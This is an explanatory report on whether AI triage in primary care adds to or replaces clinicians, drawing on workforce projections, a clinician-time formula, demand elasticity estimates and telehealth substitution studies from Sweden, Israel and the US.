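# Does AI triage add to the supply of clinicians or replace them?

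## What AI triage does, and what adding to or replacing clinicians means

AI triage is software that questions a patient about a health problem, judges how urgent it is, and directs the patient to self-care, a clinician or emergency care. Some systems also propose treatment. The software works in front-line care, a patient's first contact with the health system about a new problem or a routine need. Receptionists, telephone nurses and family doctors (general practitioners, or GPs, in Britain) have traditionally done this sorting. An extra conversation with software costs very little, far less than an extra hour of a clinician's time. Cheap front-line care could therefore free clinicians for the patients who need them most, or it could lead health systems to employ fewer of them.

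At HLTH, a health-technology conference held in Las Vegas in November 2026, experts predicted that within a few years AI would either let primary care doctors manage more patients or replace them altogether, according to *AI is coming for primary care* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026). A week earlier, Oura, which makes smart rings that track heart rate and breathing, announced plans to buy Counsel Health, an AI-based primary care company, for $625 million in cash, according to *Oura makes bet on AI in healthcare with $625M Counsel Health buy* (Reuter, 2026). In late September, the consulting firm McKinsey estimated that AI can already perform 16% to 22% of US outpatient care, according to *RFK Jr.'s AI claims spark physician backlash* (Landi, 2026).

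Many patients use AI without waiting for their doctors to adopt it. Health Data Management's *Doctors disagree on whether AI's time savings will reach patients* (2026) cites a March 2026 poll by the health research organisation KFF, in which 32% of US adults said they had used AI for health information or advice in the past year. Of those users, 65% said a major reason was to get quick, immediate advice.

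In the summer of 2026, National Health Service (NHS) England confirmed in *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times* that an AI triage tool in the NHS App will reach more than 200,000 patients within twelve months and every user of the app by April 2028. Pulse's *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool* gives the tool's name as "My NHS GP" and traces the 2028 date to the government's 10-year plan for health. The first trial, at a rural Sussex practice with 23,000 patients, found that 29% fewer people queued on the phone, but this figure doesn't show whether doctors' hours changed. Patients will still be able to contact their practice in the traditional ways.

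### One sore throat, three designs

These products differ mainly in the point at which a clinician gets involved. Suppose a woman of thirty wakes with a sore throat and a fever. Most sore throats come from viruses and clear up without treatment. A minority are bacterial and may need an antibiotic, and a very few are emergencies, in which the patient has trouble breathing or swallowing saliva. Any triage system has to tell these cases apart, and it can err by sending her to more urgent care than she needs (over-triage) or less urgent care than she needs (under-triage).

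With an advice-only system, such as a symptom checker or a general chatbot, the patient describes her symptoms and answers questions about how long they have lasted and how well she can swallow. The software recommends rest and painkillers, a pharmacist, a doctor or an emergency department. No clinician sees the exchange, and she decides whether to follow the advice, which may prevent a visit or prompt one. Haider Warraich, a cardiologist and program manager at the US health research agency ARPA-H, told the HLTH audience about two patients whom ChatGPT had prompted to seek care for serious symptoms. One of them had had a heart attack, according to Health Data Management. Two anecdotes cannot show how often this happens, but they illustrate how advice-only software can also create work for doctors.

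An intake system collects the same information for a clinician, who makes the decision. *NHS App AI triage tool pilot highlights benefits* (HTN, 2026) describes a tool that adapts its follow-up questions to her answers, can ask for photos, and sends the practice a summary of her symptoms. A GP can then use the summary to judge how soon to see her. Tampa General Hospital in Florida will open a similar service with the company K Health in early 2027. K Health's AI will take the history before each video visit, and the hospital's own physicians will provide the care, from 9 a.m. to 7 p.m. every day (Shryock, 2026, *Health systems turn to AI-enabled virtual primary care to close access gaps*).

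A single product can do both advice and intake. The NHS tool either passes information to clinicians or directs the patient straight to a service, which may be a pharmacy or self-care advice. If it sends the woman with the sore throat to a pharmacist, her GP may spend no time on her. Counsel's service inside the Oura app adds intake when the user pays. Oura offers the medical AI free for 30 days and charges $159 a year for unlimited access to the AI and to doctors, who can see the user's earlier conversation with the AI.

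The remaining design lets software act alone within limits that clinicians or regulators have set in advance. For a sore throat, it might follow a written protocol that checks for danger signs, orders a throat swab, issues a standard antibiotic if the swab is positive and the patient has no allergy, and hands any case outside those limits to a doctor. Clinicians would spend time only on the exceptions and on checking the system's record. Booking is the mildest form of acting alone, because a mistaken booking wastes a slot or delays care, which is much less serious than a mistaken prescription. Rapid Health's Smart Triage already lets more than a million patients book appointments through the NHS App, according to The Next Web's *NHS App will use AI to triage patients*. Counsel wants to go further than booking. Alagappan (2026), in *Introducing a new era of care*, describes the company's present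 service as clinically supervised and says it is building an autonomous one.

How far AI can take over clinicians' work depends largely on the law. Scope-of-practice rules set which tasks a licensed health worker may do, and under whose supervision. Software can draft a prescription for a doctor to sign without any change to those rules, but software that issues the prescription itself needs a permission that was designed for people.

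### Complement, substitute and four meanings of "replace"

Economists call a technology a complement to clinicians if it makes their work more valuable, so that health systems want more of that work, and a substitute if it does the work in their place, so that health systems want less. The distinction depends on total demand for clinicians' work, which can't be judged from one task. For example, intake software substitutes for the minutes a doctor would have spent taking a history, but if each visit then costs less and more people come in, demand for doctors' hours may still rise.

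The same group of workers can replace physicians in some settings and add to their capacity in others. Researchers at the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) describe how physician assistants and nurse practitioners (nurses with graduate training who can diagnose and prescribe) take over simpler primary care cases, such as urinary tract infections and low back pain. In oncology and surgery, they let specialists see more patients.

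"Replace" is a looser word than "substitute", and people on opposite sides of the argument often use it for different things. Take an imaginary practice with five doctors and 10,000 patients, and suppose that software takes over a fifth of the doctors' work. Any of these outcomes could follow:

1. Fewer hours per patient. The five doctors keep their jobs and take on another 2,500 patients. Each patient gets a fifth less of a doctor's time.
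2. Fewer posts. The practice stays at 10,000 patients, and when one doctor retires it hires nobody.
3. Lower pay. All five stay, but the practice could now manage with fewer of them or with less highly trained staff, and their salaries fall.
4. A machine at first contact. The practice keeps five doctors on the same pay and hours, and they use the freed time for longer visits. A patient with a new problem meets software first and reaches a doctor only through it.

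The optimistic forecast from HLTH that doctors will manage more patients is the first of these outcomes. It increases the supply of clinicians for people who had no doctor but reduces it for those who already had one.

The NHS could reduce clinical posts without dismissing anyone. pharmaphorum's *AI-powered triage is coming to the NHS App* mentions a report, leaked in May 2026, that said AI would let the NHS save money by reining in its recruitment targets. Nobody would lose a job under such a plan, so layoff figures would not show its effect. Years later, the NHS would have fewer doctors and nurses than if it had kept its earlier targets.

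The pay gap between professions gives employers a motive to shift work from doctors to nurse practitioners. *State of the Primary Care Workforce, 2025* (2025), from the US Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), gives average earnings of $281,000 for family doctors in 2024 and $120,000 for nurse practitioners in primary care in 2023. If software let nurse practitioners handle more of family doctors' cases, an employer could save money without employing fewer clinicians.

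Companies most openly advertise using software for a patient's first contact. Alagappan calls Counsel a "modern front door" that replaces nurse triage lines and telehealth, so the workers most directly at risk of replacement are telephone nurses and doctors on video calls. Ragu Rajan, a GP at the Sussex practice, said the NHS tool had not replaced the doctors' judgement and had given them back time to use it. The two descriptions are compatible, because a practice can hand first contact to software and keep all its doctors.

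Whether AI triage adds to clinicians or replaces them depends heavily on how the health system is paid. Fee-for-service pays a practice for each visit or procedure, so the practice loses income when software resolves a patient's sore throat at home. Capitation pays a fixed sum per enrolled patient regardless of the care they receive, so the practice saves money in the same case. Neither arrangement by itself rewards a doctor for spending longer with the next patient, and Warraich asked at HLTH what incentive there would be to do so.

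### How large the shortage is, and by whose measure

If many patients are going without care, clinicians can use the time that software saves to treat them, and they have less to fear from the software. The usual evidence of unmet need is workforce projections. The AAMC, which represents US medical schools and teaching hospitals, commissioned its latest projections from the analytics firm GlobalData, which modeled several scenarios of supply and demand in 2023. *The National Physician Shortage* (2025) gives the ranges. HRSA runs its own simulation model, and Advisory Board (2026) reports the model's total for all specialties. The World Health Organization counts health workers of every kind worldwide in *Health workforce strategy & global governance processes*.

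| Projection | Shortage | Year |
|---|---|---|
| AAMC, all US physicians (*The National Physician Shortage*) | 13,500 to 86,000 | 2036 |
| AAMC, US primary care physicians (*The National Physician Shortage*) | 20,200 to 40,400 | 2036 |
| HRSA, all US physicians (Advisory Board) | 141,160 full-time equivalents | 2038 |
| HRSA, US primary care physicians (HRSA) | 70,610 full-time equivalents | 2038 |
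| WHO, health workers worldwide (WHO) | 11 million | 2030 |

These numbers change a lot between editions. HRSA previously projected a shortage of 187,130 physicians in 2037, about 46,000 more than in its current projection, made a year later. WHO's figure was 18 million in 2016 and fell to 10 million before the latest increase. WHO's *Global Strategy on Human Resources for Health* warned that the 10 million figure was based mainly on pre-COVID-19 trends.

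How need is measured matters even more. HRSA calculates that 15,628 more physicians would end every official primary care shortage designation, based on a standard of one doctor per 3,500 people. The AAMC estimated that the country would have needed about 202,800 more physicians in 2021 for underserved communities to get care at the same rate as people with better access, according to the Minnesota Medical Association's *Physician Shortfall Could be up to 86K in 12 Years*. The larger number covers all specialties, which explains some of the difference. Most of the rest is probably because the AAMC estimate includes care that people would use if they could get it.

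The models' productivity assumptions make them a weak basis for conclusions about AI. HRSA defines a full-time equivalent as forty hours of work a week and divides projected supply by projected demand. To convert patients' demand into a number of doctors, modellers must assume how much of a doctor's time each patient takes, and they usually carry present staffing patterns forward. HRSA's results look odd for this reason. Alongside the shortage of 70,610 primary care doctors, the agency projects a surplus of 72,910 nurse practitioners and 6,660 physician assistants, whose combined hours would exceed those of the missing doctors.

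The AAMC researchers doubt that such a shortage and such a surplus can coexist, and they say physician projections too often ignore how other clinicians' roles are changing. They worked with the research organisation RAND to build a different model, which allows work to move between professions. In its preliminary results, nurse practitioners and physician assistants help meet the demand for primary care within a decade, while the other specialties stay short of physicians for at least thirty years. The researchers say this depends on health systems sending each patient to the right clinician (the job AI triage is meant to do), which they think present systems cannot do well.

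A McKinsey Health Institute model, built with the West Health Institute, gives a less optimistic timeline. It starts from the care people ought to receive, about 1.2 billion primary care visits for 250 million US adults in 2025. According to Becker's *Could the primary care workforce finally see relief?*, the model projects that the gap will shrink but last through 2050.

HRSA expects the supply of primary care doctors in 2038 to meet 80% of demand, which implies a supply of about 282,000 full-time doctors and a demand for about 353,000. To eliminate the national shortage on paper, AI would have to reduce the time each patient needs from a doctor by roughly a fifth. McKinsey estimates that AI can already do 16% to 22% of outpatient care, a range that includes that figure. The match is at most suggestive, because outpatient care includes much that primary care doctors never do, and health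 systems will not hand over every task that software can perform. The saving would also have to be larger outside metropolitan areas, where HRSA expects supply to meet only 61% of demand. Doctors there would have to save almost two fifths of their time per patient.

The calculation also holds the supply of doctors fixed. The AAMC's president, David Skorton, warned that shortfalls would exceed the published range without further investment in training physicians. A government that cut training places because it expected AI to fill the gap would reduce the supply on which the projection depends.

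For now, many practices could use a saved hour. In *As a family doc, I'm not ready to surrender*, McCormick (2026) writes that his in-person appointments are booked three to four months ahead, more than two decades after people at medical school told him that nurse practitioners, physician assistants and urgent care would replace him. His bookings show demand from patients who already have a doctor, whereas the AAMC's figure of 202,800 missing physicians reflects care that people would use if they had better access. A clinic can hire to meet that need only if someone agrees to pay.

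## How to count the clinician hours that AI triage saves or adds

AI triage can easily fail to save clinicians any time, in which case there is no saved hour for anyone to pay for. A free service that is open all night attracts people who would otherwise have waited for a sore throat to pass, and it sends some of them to a doctor. Clinicians may also have to check what the software wrote. If this extra work takes longer than the work the software replaces, a practice could be busier even after handing thousands of contacts to AI triage.

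### Minutes per contact

The effect of a single contact on clinicians' time depends on four quantities:

- The substitution share, s, is the fraction of contacts that replace a visit the patient would otherwise have made. The remaining contacts are new use.
- The pass-on rate, r, is the fraction of contacts that end with the patient seeing a clinician anyway.
- The length of a visit, in minutes, is t.
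- The review time, q, is the number of minutes a clinician spends checking or signing off what the AI produced.

On average, a contact spares clinicians s·t minutes of visits. It costs them r·t minutes with the patients whom the software passes on, plus q minutes of review. The change in clinician time per contact is therefore

r·t + q − s·t

and clinicians save time only if s·t is larger than r·t + q. A patient who would have seen the doctor anyway, and whom the software passes on, counts in both s and r. The two visits cancel out, and the practice has lost the review time.

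Suppose that a visit takes 15 minutes, clinicians spend two minutes reviewing each AI triage contact, and 45 of every 100 contacts replace a visit. Per 100 contacts, clinicians avoid 675 minutes of visits and spend 200 minutes on review. If the software refers 20 patients to them, they spend another 300 minutes seeing those patients, so they save 175 minutes overall, or less than two minutes per contact. If it refers 40, seeing them takes 600 minutes, and clinicians spend 125 minutes more than they save.

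The highest pass-on rate at which clinicians still break even is s − q/t. The table gives this rate for four substitution shares, which are only proxies for AI because they all come from telehealth, where the patient talks to a human doctor online. *Direct-To-Consumer Telehealth May Increase Access To Care But Does Not Decrease Spending* (Ashwood and colleagues, 2017) estimates 12% from US insurance claims. *An App Call a Day Keeps the Patient Away?* (Ellegård, Kjellsson and Mattisson, 2021) estimates 45% for young adults in Sweden. *Nine Health Systems Show Telehealth Replaces, Not Adds, Medicare Visits* (American Telemedicine Association, 2025) gives 74%, a figure from nine US health systems and a trade group, and contrasts it with the 30% that the Congressional Budget Office has traditionally assumed.

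| Substitution share | Break-even pass-on rate, no review | With 2 minutes of review | With 5 minutes of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% (Ashwood and colleagues) | 12% | Never saves time | Never saves time |
| 30% (Congressional Budget Office, in American Telemedicine Association) | 30% | 17% | Never saves time |
| 45% (Ellegård and colleagues) | 45% | 32% | 12% |
| 74% (American Telemedicine Association) | 74% | 61% | 41% |

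If 12% of contacts replace a visit, each contact saves clinicians 1.8 minutes of visits on average but adds two minutes of review, so the service adds to their work even if the software never refers a patient to them. Three more minutes of review per contact add as much work as referring another fifth of the patients. A health system that asks doctors to read every transcript carefully may lose the whole saving.

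The rates in the table are probably a little strict, because the formula double-counts visits by patients whom the online doctor sent on to a clinic. Ellegård and colleagues measured the net fall in in-person visits, so their 45% already accounts for those visits. They found that such visits didn't lower the share by much.

AI can save clinician time at substitution shares that are too low for telehealth to save any. In the formula, an online consultation with a doctor counts as a very long review. If it takes ten minutes, telehealth saves clinician time only when more than two thirds of consultations replace a 15-minute visit.

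Intake software sends nearly every patient on to a clinician. With s and r both close to one, it saves clinician time only if it shortens the visit by more than the time the clinician spends reading its summary.

Clinicians don't review what an advice-only chatbot says, so it saves them time if it prevents more visits than it prompts. The nearest direct figure is in Raynes and Maese's *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, which reports a Gallup survey of more than 5,500 US adults in late 2025. Of those who had used AI for health information in the previous 30 days, 14% said its advice had led them to skip a visit. The share of contacts that replace a visit is probably smaller, because a person who asks ten questions and skips one visit has replaced a visit in only a tenth of them. Many users weren't looking for a replacement, since 59% had used AI to do research before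 seeing a doctor and 56% had done so afterwards. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* reports that in June 2026, 34% of US adults said they use chatbots for health and 15% said they use them to help decide whether to go to a doctor. Neither survey gives the number of visits that chatbots prompted, and without it nobody can tell whether these conversations save doctors time or add to their work.

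### From hours to jobs

Suppose now that AI does save time, and that treating an episode of illness takes 30% fewer clinician hours than before. Health systems would need 30% fewer hours only if patients sought the same amount of care. If care also becomes cheaper, they will seek more. Economists measure this response by the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in use for each 1% change in price. It is normally negative, because people buy less of what costs more, and the figures below drop the minus sign. If h is the fall in hours per episode, p the fall in price and e the elasticity, then

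new hours ÷ old hours = (1 − h) × (1 − p)^(−e)

The price will probably fall by a smaller percentage than the hours, because a practice still has to pay for its rooms, other staff and software. This example assumes that the price falls by 20%.

The standard estimate of the elasticity comes from the RAND Health Insurance Experiment, which randomly assigned American families to insurance plans under which they paid different shares of their medical bills. *Health Insurance and the Demand for Medical Care* (Manning, Newhouse and colleagues, 1987) puts it at about 0.2. At that elasticity, patients would use 4.6% more care, and clinicians' hours would fall to 0.70 × 1.046, or about 73% of their old level. Hours would stay constant only if patients used 43% more care, which would require an elasticity of about 1.6, eight times the RAND figure.

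The RAND data are about half a century old, but recent Japanese estimates are no higher. In October 2022, Japan doubled the share of the bill that better-off people aged 75 and over pay, to 20%. *Impacts of cost-sharing rate increment on the expenditure of outpatient care* (Kusama, Tamada and colleagues, 2026) found that spending on this group's physician visits fell by 8%, an elasticity of 0.137. *No Cost Sharing for Public Assistance Recipients and Health Service Usage* reports an elasticity of 0.15 for medical visits when people started to receive public assistance and their care became free. With either elasticity, hours settle at 72%. *Empirical Models of Demand for Out-Patient Physician Services*, a literature review, found estimates elsewhere from below 0.10 to above 1, with higher values for poorer patients and where people had alternatives to the doctor. Even an elasticity of 1 would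 leave hours at 88%.

A larger fall in price would help, but probably not enough to keep total hours constant. Even if the price fell by the full 30%, in step with the hours, demand would need an elasticity of 1. At the RAND elasticity, the price would have to fall by 83%, which is hard to imagine while clinicians still do 70% of the work.

An insurer can, however, cut what the patient pays by any amount. In the RAND experiment, people with catastrophic insurance, which covers only very large bills, spent 31% less than people with free care. Free care therefore raised spending by 45%, slightly more than the 43% required here. But that increase applies to people who previously paid for most of their care themselves. Patients with good insurance have less to gain from a lower price, and NHS patients already see a GP for free.

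Demand for convenient care may be much more sensitive to price than demand for in-person care. Ellegård and colleagues found that online consultations among young Swedes fell by half when patients turned 20 and had to start paying a fee of about €25. *Effects of primary care cost-sharing among young adults* reports that a copayment starting at the same age reduced in-person visits to primary care doctors by only 7.1%. The two fees may have differed in size, but the difference in response is large, and a free AI service could well attract far more new use than an elasticity of 0.2 implies.

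Much of that new use would never reach a clinician. If the software passes 20% of contacts on to clinicians, and they spend two minutes reviewing every contact, a new contact takes an average of five minutes of their time, while one that replaces a visit saves ten. Two new contacts therefore cancel the saving from one replaced visit. Very convenient software could increase clinicians' hours, though they would spend part of the added time reading transcripts.

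### Patients who are already waiting

The elasticity calculation assumes that everyone who wants care at the current price gets it. Where care is in short supply, freed clinician hours go first to people who were waiting for care or had given up on getting it.

In a group of practices with the national shortfall that HRSA projects for 2038, doctors would work 100 hours a week while their patients wanted 125. If AI cut the hours per episode by 30% and the price by 20%, patients would want about 91 hours at an elasticity of 0.2. The doctors would lose 9% of their hours, instead of the 27% they would lose without a shortage, and all their patients would get care. In metropolitan areas, where HRSA expects supply to meet 83% of demand, the loss would be 12%. Outside metropolitan areas, where supply meets 61%, patients would still want 120 hours from doctors who can offer 100, so those doctors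 would lose no hours and the shortage would continue.

Doctors who make this argument usually have such a shortage in mind. Wachter writes in *Will The AI Jobpocalypse Hit Healthcare?* that even a 10% to 20% drop in specialist consultations would only ease an existing shortage. He expects few doctors or nurses to lose their jobs over the next decade, but far larger losses among administrative staff. His range is consistent with the arithmetic for a system that is a fifth short, where a 30% saving would more than cover the shortage.

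The result also depends on how large the unmet need is. The McKinsey Health Institute's model estimates that US primary care fell short by 170 million visits in 2025, about 14% of the visits people should have had, according to Becker's. With that gap, the same AI would reduce hours by 15%. The model projects that the gap will shrink to 96 million visits by 2040 and 82 million by 2050, largely because the number of nurse practitioners keeps growing. If AI saves time later, there would therefore be fewer unmet visits to use it on. McKinsey also says the gap could be closed by 2050 if each clinician saw one more patient a day, which would take a 25% cut in administrative time, or if the country added 20,000 clinicians. If software makes the extra daily patient possible, those 20,000 jobs would not be created.

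A practice can have a long waiting list without a continuing shortage of clinician hours. If as many patients join the list each week as leave it, the practice has a backlog that it needs to clear only once. Suppose a practice provides 100 hours of visits a week and is booked 90 days ahead, roughly as McCormick is. Its list holds about 1,290 hours of visits. AI would cut the hours needed by 30%, which would reduce the list to about 900 hours and free 30 hours a week. Those 30 hours would clear the list in about seven months. After that they would be spare, unless more patients came.

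Shorter waits would bring in more patients, because waiting deters people much as a price does. *The effect of hospital spending on waiting times* (Brindley, 2023) cites English estimates of around 0.1 or 0.2 for the elasticity of demand with respect to waiting time, so halving the wait raises demand by 7% to 15%. Where care is free, waits can fall a long way even though the price can't. If waiting time replaces price in the formula and the elasticity is 0.2, the practice's doctors would stay fully busy once the wait had dropped from 90 days to about 15. At 0.1, the wait would have to drop to two and a half days. Both results apply the estimates beyond the hospital care they come from, and the estimates may not hold when a wait almost vanishes. Still, the results suggest that a free system with long queues could absorb a 30% saving and keep all its doctors, which price cuts alone could hardly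 achieve.

These examples all assume that the payer keeps funding 100 hours. It could instead fund 70, which would be enough to treat the same number of patients as before, and the queue would not change.

### The "lump of labour" reply

In economics, the "lump of labour" fallacy is the belief that there is a fixed amount of work to do, so a machine that does some of it must leave less for people. Dhruv Khullar, a hospital doctor and health policy researcher, argued in the New England Journal of Medicine in August 2026 that fears about clinical jobs rest partly on this fallacy. Weill Cornell Medicine's *How Will AI Impact the Future of the Clinical Workforce?* reports that he accepts AI could replace some kinds of health care job but thinks it could expand the clinical workforce in the long run.

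The amount of health work is not fixed. Health care and social assistance added 693,000 US jobs in 2025, according to an opinion article in Newsday. The estimate that hours fall to 73% already allows for 4.6% growth in care. To overturn that estimate, Khullar needs care to grow by 43%, and he gives three reasons to expect more growth than price alone would bring.

One is the Jevons paradox, named after the nineteenth-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. Khullar's medical examples are cataract surgery and joint replacement. Both came to need less clinical effort per operation, and many more patients had them. The low elasticities above don't apply to these cases because the operations became safer and recovery became quicker, so more people wanted them at any given price. The RAND experiment changed only what patients paid for the same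 care. AI triage might similarly improve care by being immediate and always available.

The comparison is weaker on who does the extra work, because every additional cataract operation needed a surgeon, while an additional conversation with triage software may need no clinician. The Jevons paradox would raise clinicians' hours mainly where the software finds illness that people would have ignored, as in Warraich's heart attack case. Such cases would add more hours for specialists than for the clinicians who used to take the first call.

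Khullar also expects AI to create new treatments and new specialities. The figures above aren't evidence for or against this, because no elasticity can capture demand for treatments that don't exist yet. But we can use them to estimate how long the long run might be. If demand for clinicians' hours grew by 2% a year for other reasons, such as an ageing population, hours would take about 16 years to climb from 73% back to their old level, which is much of the career of a medical student choosing a speciality today.

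His remaining argument uses O-ring theory, which holds that when a result depends on many linked steps, failure at any one can ruin it. Suppose care takes ten steps that must all succeed, and AI will take over nine that each now have a 95% chance of success. The chance that all nine succeed is 63%. If AI raises each to 99%, that chance becomes 91%. An improvement in the tenth step, which a clinician still performs, is then worth 45% more to the patient, because the other steps are less likely to fail. This is a sound reason to call AI a complement to the clinician's remaining work, and it may support clinicians' pay. But it doesn't determine how many hours of that work a health system will buy, since a hospital could value the tenth step more and still employ fewer people to perform it.

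### What the formula leaves out

The per-contact formula treats all visits as equally long, which is unlikely to be true because software will mostly resolve simple problems and pass on complicated ones. In the earlier case, 45% of contacts replace a visit and review takes two minutes. If the replaced visits would have lasted ten minutes and those the software passes on last 20, the break-even pass-on rate falls from 32% to 12.5%. A practice that multiplies the number of avoided visits by its average visit length will overestimate its savings, and its doctors' days will become harder because more of their visits will be complicated.

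The value of a saved minute also depends on which profession saves it. Some of the new online consultations in Sweden would otherwise have gone to nurses or midwives, so counting only doctors' visits misses the time those staff saved. In an AI service, nurses might do the reviewing while doctors' visits fall, or the reverse, so a full account would need to count each profession's time separately.

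The formula also doesn't measure the quality of care. It counts ten minutes saved because a patient needed no doctor the same as ten minutes saved because the software wrongly told a patient to stay at home. In the Gallup survey, 11% of recent users of AI health information said it had recommended something they believed was unsafe. Many doctors would count longer visits for the remaining patients as the best use of AI, but the formula counts them only as a smaller saving.

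Some triage errors create work later. If one contact in 50 leads to an extra two hours of care weeks afterwards, that adds an average of 2.4 minutes per contact, more than the whole review time in the example. Studies of telehealth give some reason to expect such delayed work. The University of Michigan's *Virtual "urgent care" may lead to higher rates of downstream follow-up care* describes a comparison of about 86,000 visits, in which patients who saw an online doctor for a respiratory infection were slightly more likely to get further care than similar patients who had gone in person. *Short- and intermediate-term impact of DTC telemedicine consultations on subsequent healthcare consumption* reports that people in Stockholm who used online doctors increased their later use of primary care more than matched patients did, mostly within a month but also two to six months afterwards. Some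 of that care may have been useful, and people who choose online doctors may differ from others in ways that matching can't remove. A trial of AI triage that stopped counting after a week would miss most of this delayed work, and so would a practice that counted only its own hours when its patients went to the hospital.

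## Whether telehealth replaced visits or added them

Estimates of the share of telehealth visits that replaced in-person visits range from zero to more than 80%. The low estimates come from direct-to-consumer telehealth, where a company other than the patient's usual practice sells the consultation. The high estimates come from health systems whose own clinicians moved some visits online. AI triage reaches patients by both routes, so the reason for the difference matters.

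### Online doctors from outside companies

Ashwood and colleagues estimated that 12% of online visits replaced visits to other providers and 88% were new use. They used insurance claims from 2011 to 2013 for more than 300,000 people and looked only at acute respiratory illnesses. They compared people who used online doctors with similar people who didn't, and measured how each group's visits to other providers changed. Annual spending on these illnesses rose by $45 for each person who used the service. At that rate of replacement, insurers pay for about eight online visits for every visit they avoid elsewhere, so an online visit would have had to cost less than an eighth as much to save them money.

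Ellegård and colleagues argue that comparisons of this kind can understate substitution. Suppose two women have the same age and medical history, and one catches a chest infection. She consults a doctor online and then visits the clinic once instead of twice. The other woman stays well and sees nobody. Their past records don't show the infection, so the online consultation appears to have added a clinic visit when it replaced one. An earlier study of Skåne, in southern Sweden, by two of the same researchers had this weakness and found no substitution.

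Surveys probably overstate how often telehealth replaces visits, because people may not like to admit that they saw a doctor for something trivial. In two American surveys that Ellegård and colleagues reviewed, most patients said their online consultation had replaced a visit, and only about 15% said they would otherwise have gone without care.

The Swedish team avoided both problems by using the €25 fee that patients had to pay from their 20th birthday. People's health doesn't change abruptly when they turn 20, so a sudden change in visits must come from the fee or from another rule that starts the same day. Västra Götaland, one of the two regions in the study, also began charging for in-person visits at 20. To account for this, the team measured how much in-person visits had dropped at that birthday among people who turned 20 before the online companies existed, and subtracted that drop.

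In 2018, people just under 20 had about 0.3 online consultations a year each. At the 20th birthday this fell by 0.15, while in-person visits were 0.067 a year higher than the older group's pattern predicted. Dividing 0.067 by 0.15 gives the 45%. The estimate for Stockholm alone, where patients pay for in-person visits from 18, was 48%. The researchers found no similar jump at the 19th or 21st birthday. The 45% estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 20 percentage points and a 95% interval of about 6% to 84%.

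The 45% also applies only to consultations that young people gave up when the price was €25. Those who kept paying may have had problems they would otherwise have taken to a clinic. If so, the share for all online consultations would be higher.

Whether online consultations replaced in-person visits depended heavily on the complaint. They replaced visits for respiratory infections completely, but the researchers found no clear replacement for skin problems or reproductive health. In ordinary Swedish primary care, midwives handle contraception, and a nurse on the practice's phone line may tell someone with a mild rash to treat it at home. The two dominant online companies had no nurse in that role, and at the larger one, Kry, about 80% of patients waited less than half an hour. Gustav Kjellsson, one of the researchers, describes the result in AlphaGalileo's *Online Doctors* as a shift towards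 more care from doctors. The apps moved simple work to the most expensive staff, whereas AI triage is supposed to move it away from them.

Only about 8% of the extra consultations came before an in-person visit that the patient needed anyway. Almost half were single conversations with no further contact in the next two weeks, which suggests that many people asked about things they would otherwise have waited out.

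### Why the extra Swedish consultations cost so little

At a substitution share of 45%, 100 online consultations replace 45 in-person visits, so the service breaks even if an online consultation costs 45% as much as a visit. Ellegård and colleagues estimate that it costs 36% as much, counting the doctor's time and the office space, so the service saves money. The saving depends on online doctors being quicker and less senior. If they took as long and earned as much as doctors in a clinic, the figure would be 52% and total costs would rise slightly.

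The regions that paid for the care did much worse. They first paid the companies about €180 for each consultation, roughly the average cost of a primary care visit. They cut the payment to €65 in 2017, but that was still about twice the cost of the doctor's time. When a region paid twice what a consultation cost to provide, 100 online consultations cost it as much as 72 in-person visits. In Västra Götaland, practices received almost all their income as a fixed sum per patient, so a visit that moved online probably saved the region very little.

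The online companies kept the difference. The money came from taxpayers or, where the health budget was fixed, from funding for patients who need a physical examination. Kjellsson attributes the regions' spending on digital care mainly to how they pay for it, because the extra care cost almost nothing overall to produce.

### Telehealth from a patient's own clinicians

When patients' regular doctors began to offer remote visits, total use rose only slightly. Zeltzer, Einav and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Increased Access to Telemedicine*, studied 12 million primary care episodes at Israel's largest health care provider. They split doctors into two groups by how readily each had switched to remote visits during the first COVID-19 lockdown, then compared the groups' patients in May and June 2020, when Israel had largely reopened. Patients whose doctors had switched more readily had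 30% of their primary care visits remotely, against 8% for the others.

These patients used 3.5% more primary care, but their care over the 30 days after a first visit cost 5% less, partly because doctors wrote slightly fewer prescriptions and referrals. Most of the additional follow-up visits were with the same doctor. The researchers found no sign that doctors missed more urinary infections, heart attacks or broken bones. Israeli doctors earn salaries, so they had little financial reason to add visits. Assuming the two groups of patients used remote care equally before the pandemic, an estimated 85% of the additional remote visits replaced other visits.

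The share was almost the same in the United States. In *The Impact Of Telemedicine On Medicare Utilization, Spending, And Quality, 2019–22*, Nakamoto, Cutler and colleagues followed 5.5 million people in Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. They compared the quarter of health systems that used telemedicine most with the quarter that used it least. Between 2019 and 2021–22, telemedicine visits per person per year grew by 1.26 more in the first group than in the second, while total visits grew by 0.21 more, or 2.2%. So 17% of the additional telemedicine visits were new use, and the other 83% replaced in-person visits. Relative to the second group, emergency department visits fell by 2.7% and spending rose by 1.6%, mostly on hospital admissions and drugs, though spending fell in some of the researchers' checks.

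Lee, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *The volume of outpatient office visits did not increase*, compared medical specialties. They counted 539 million office visits by 60.5 million people in traditional Medicare from January 2019 to June 2024.

| Group of specialties | Telehealth share of visits after the pandemic | Change in total visits |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 43.8% | −18% |
| Primary care and many other specialties | 9.1% | −17% |
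| Mostly surgical, such as eye and orthopaedic surgery | 5.3% | −14% |

Visits fell most in the specialties that used telehealth most. This is good evidence against a surge in use, but it doesn't show that telehealth caused the decline. In Gavin (2026), *With telehealth coverage on the brink*, Lee suggests that the decline may reflect the shortage of clinicians in primary care and mental health, including burned-out clinicians who offer fewer appointments. The data leave out therapists whom patients paid out of pocket and the half of Medicare members in private Medicare Advantage plans.

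*Telemedicine Adoption, US Ambulatory Visits, and Total Medical Spending, 2019-2023* (Mafi, Vangala and colleagues, 2026) covered those plans, along with employer insurance and Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes. It followed 3.04 million adults who made 120 million visits. Telemedicine accounted for 41% of visits in 2020 in the fifth of regions that adopted it most, and 2.5% in the fifth that adopted it least. Visits in the high-adoption regions fell by 2.4% relative to the low-adoption regions, with a 95% interval from an 8.1% fall to a 3.6% rise. Spending fell by 0.5%, with a much wider interval. The researchers had expected more visits under fee-for-service and fewer under capitation, but they found no significant change under any type of insurance.

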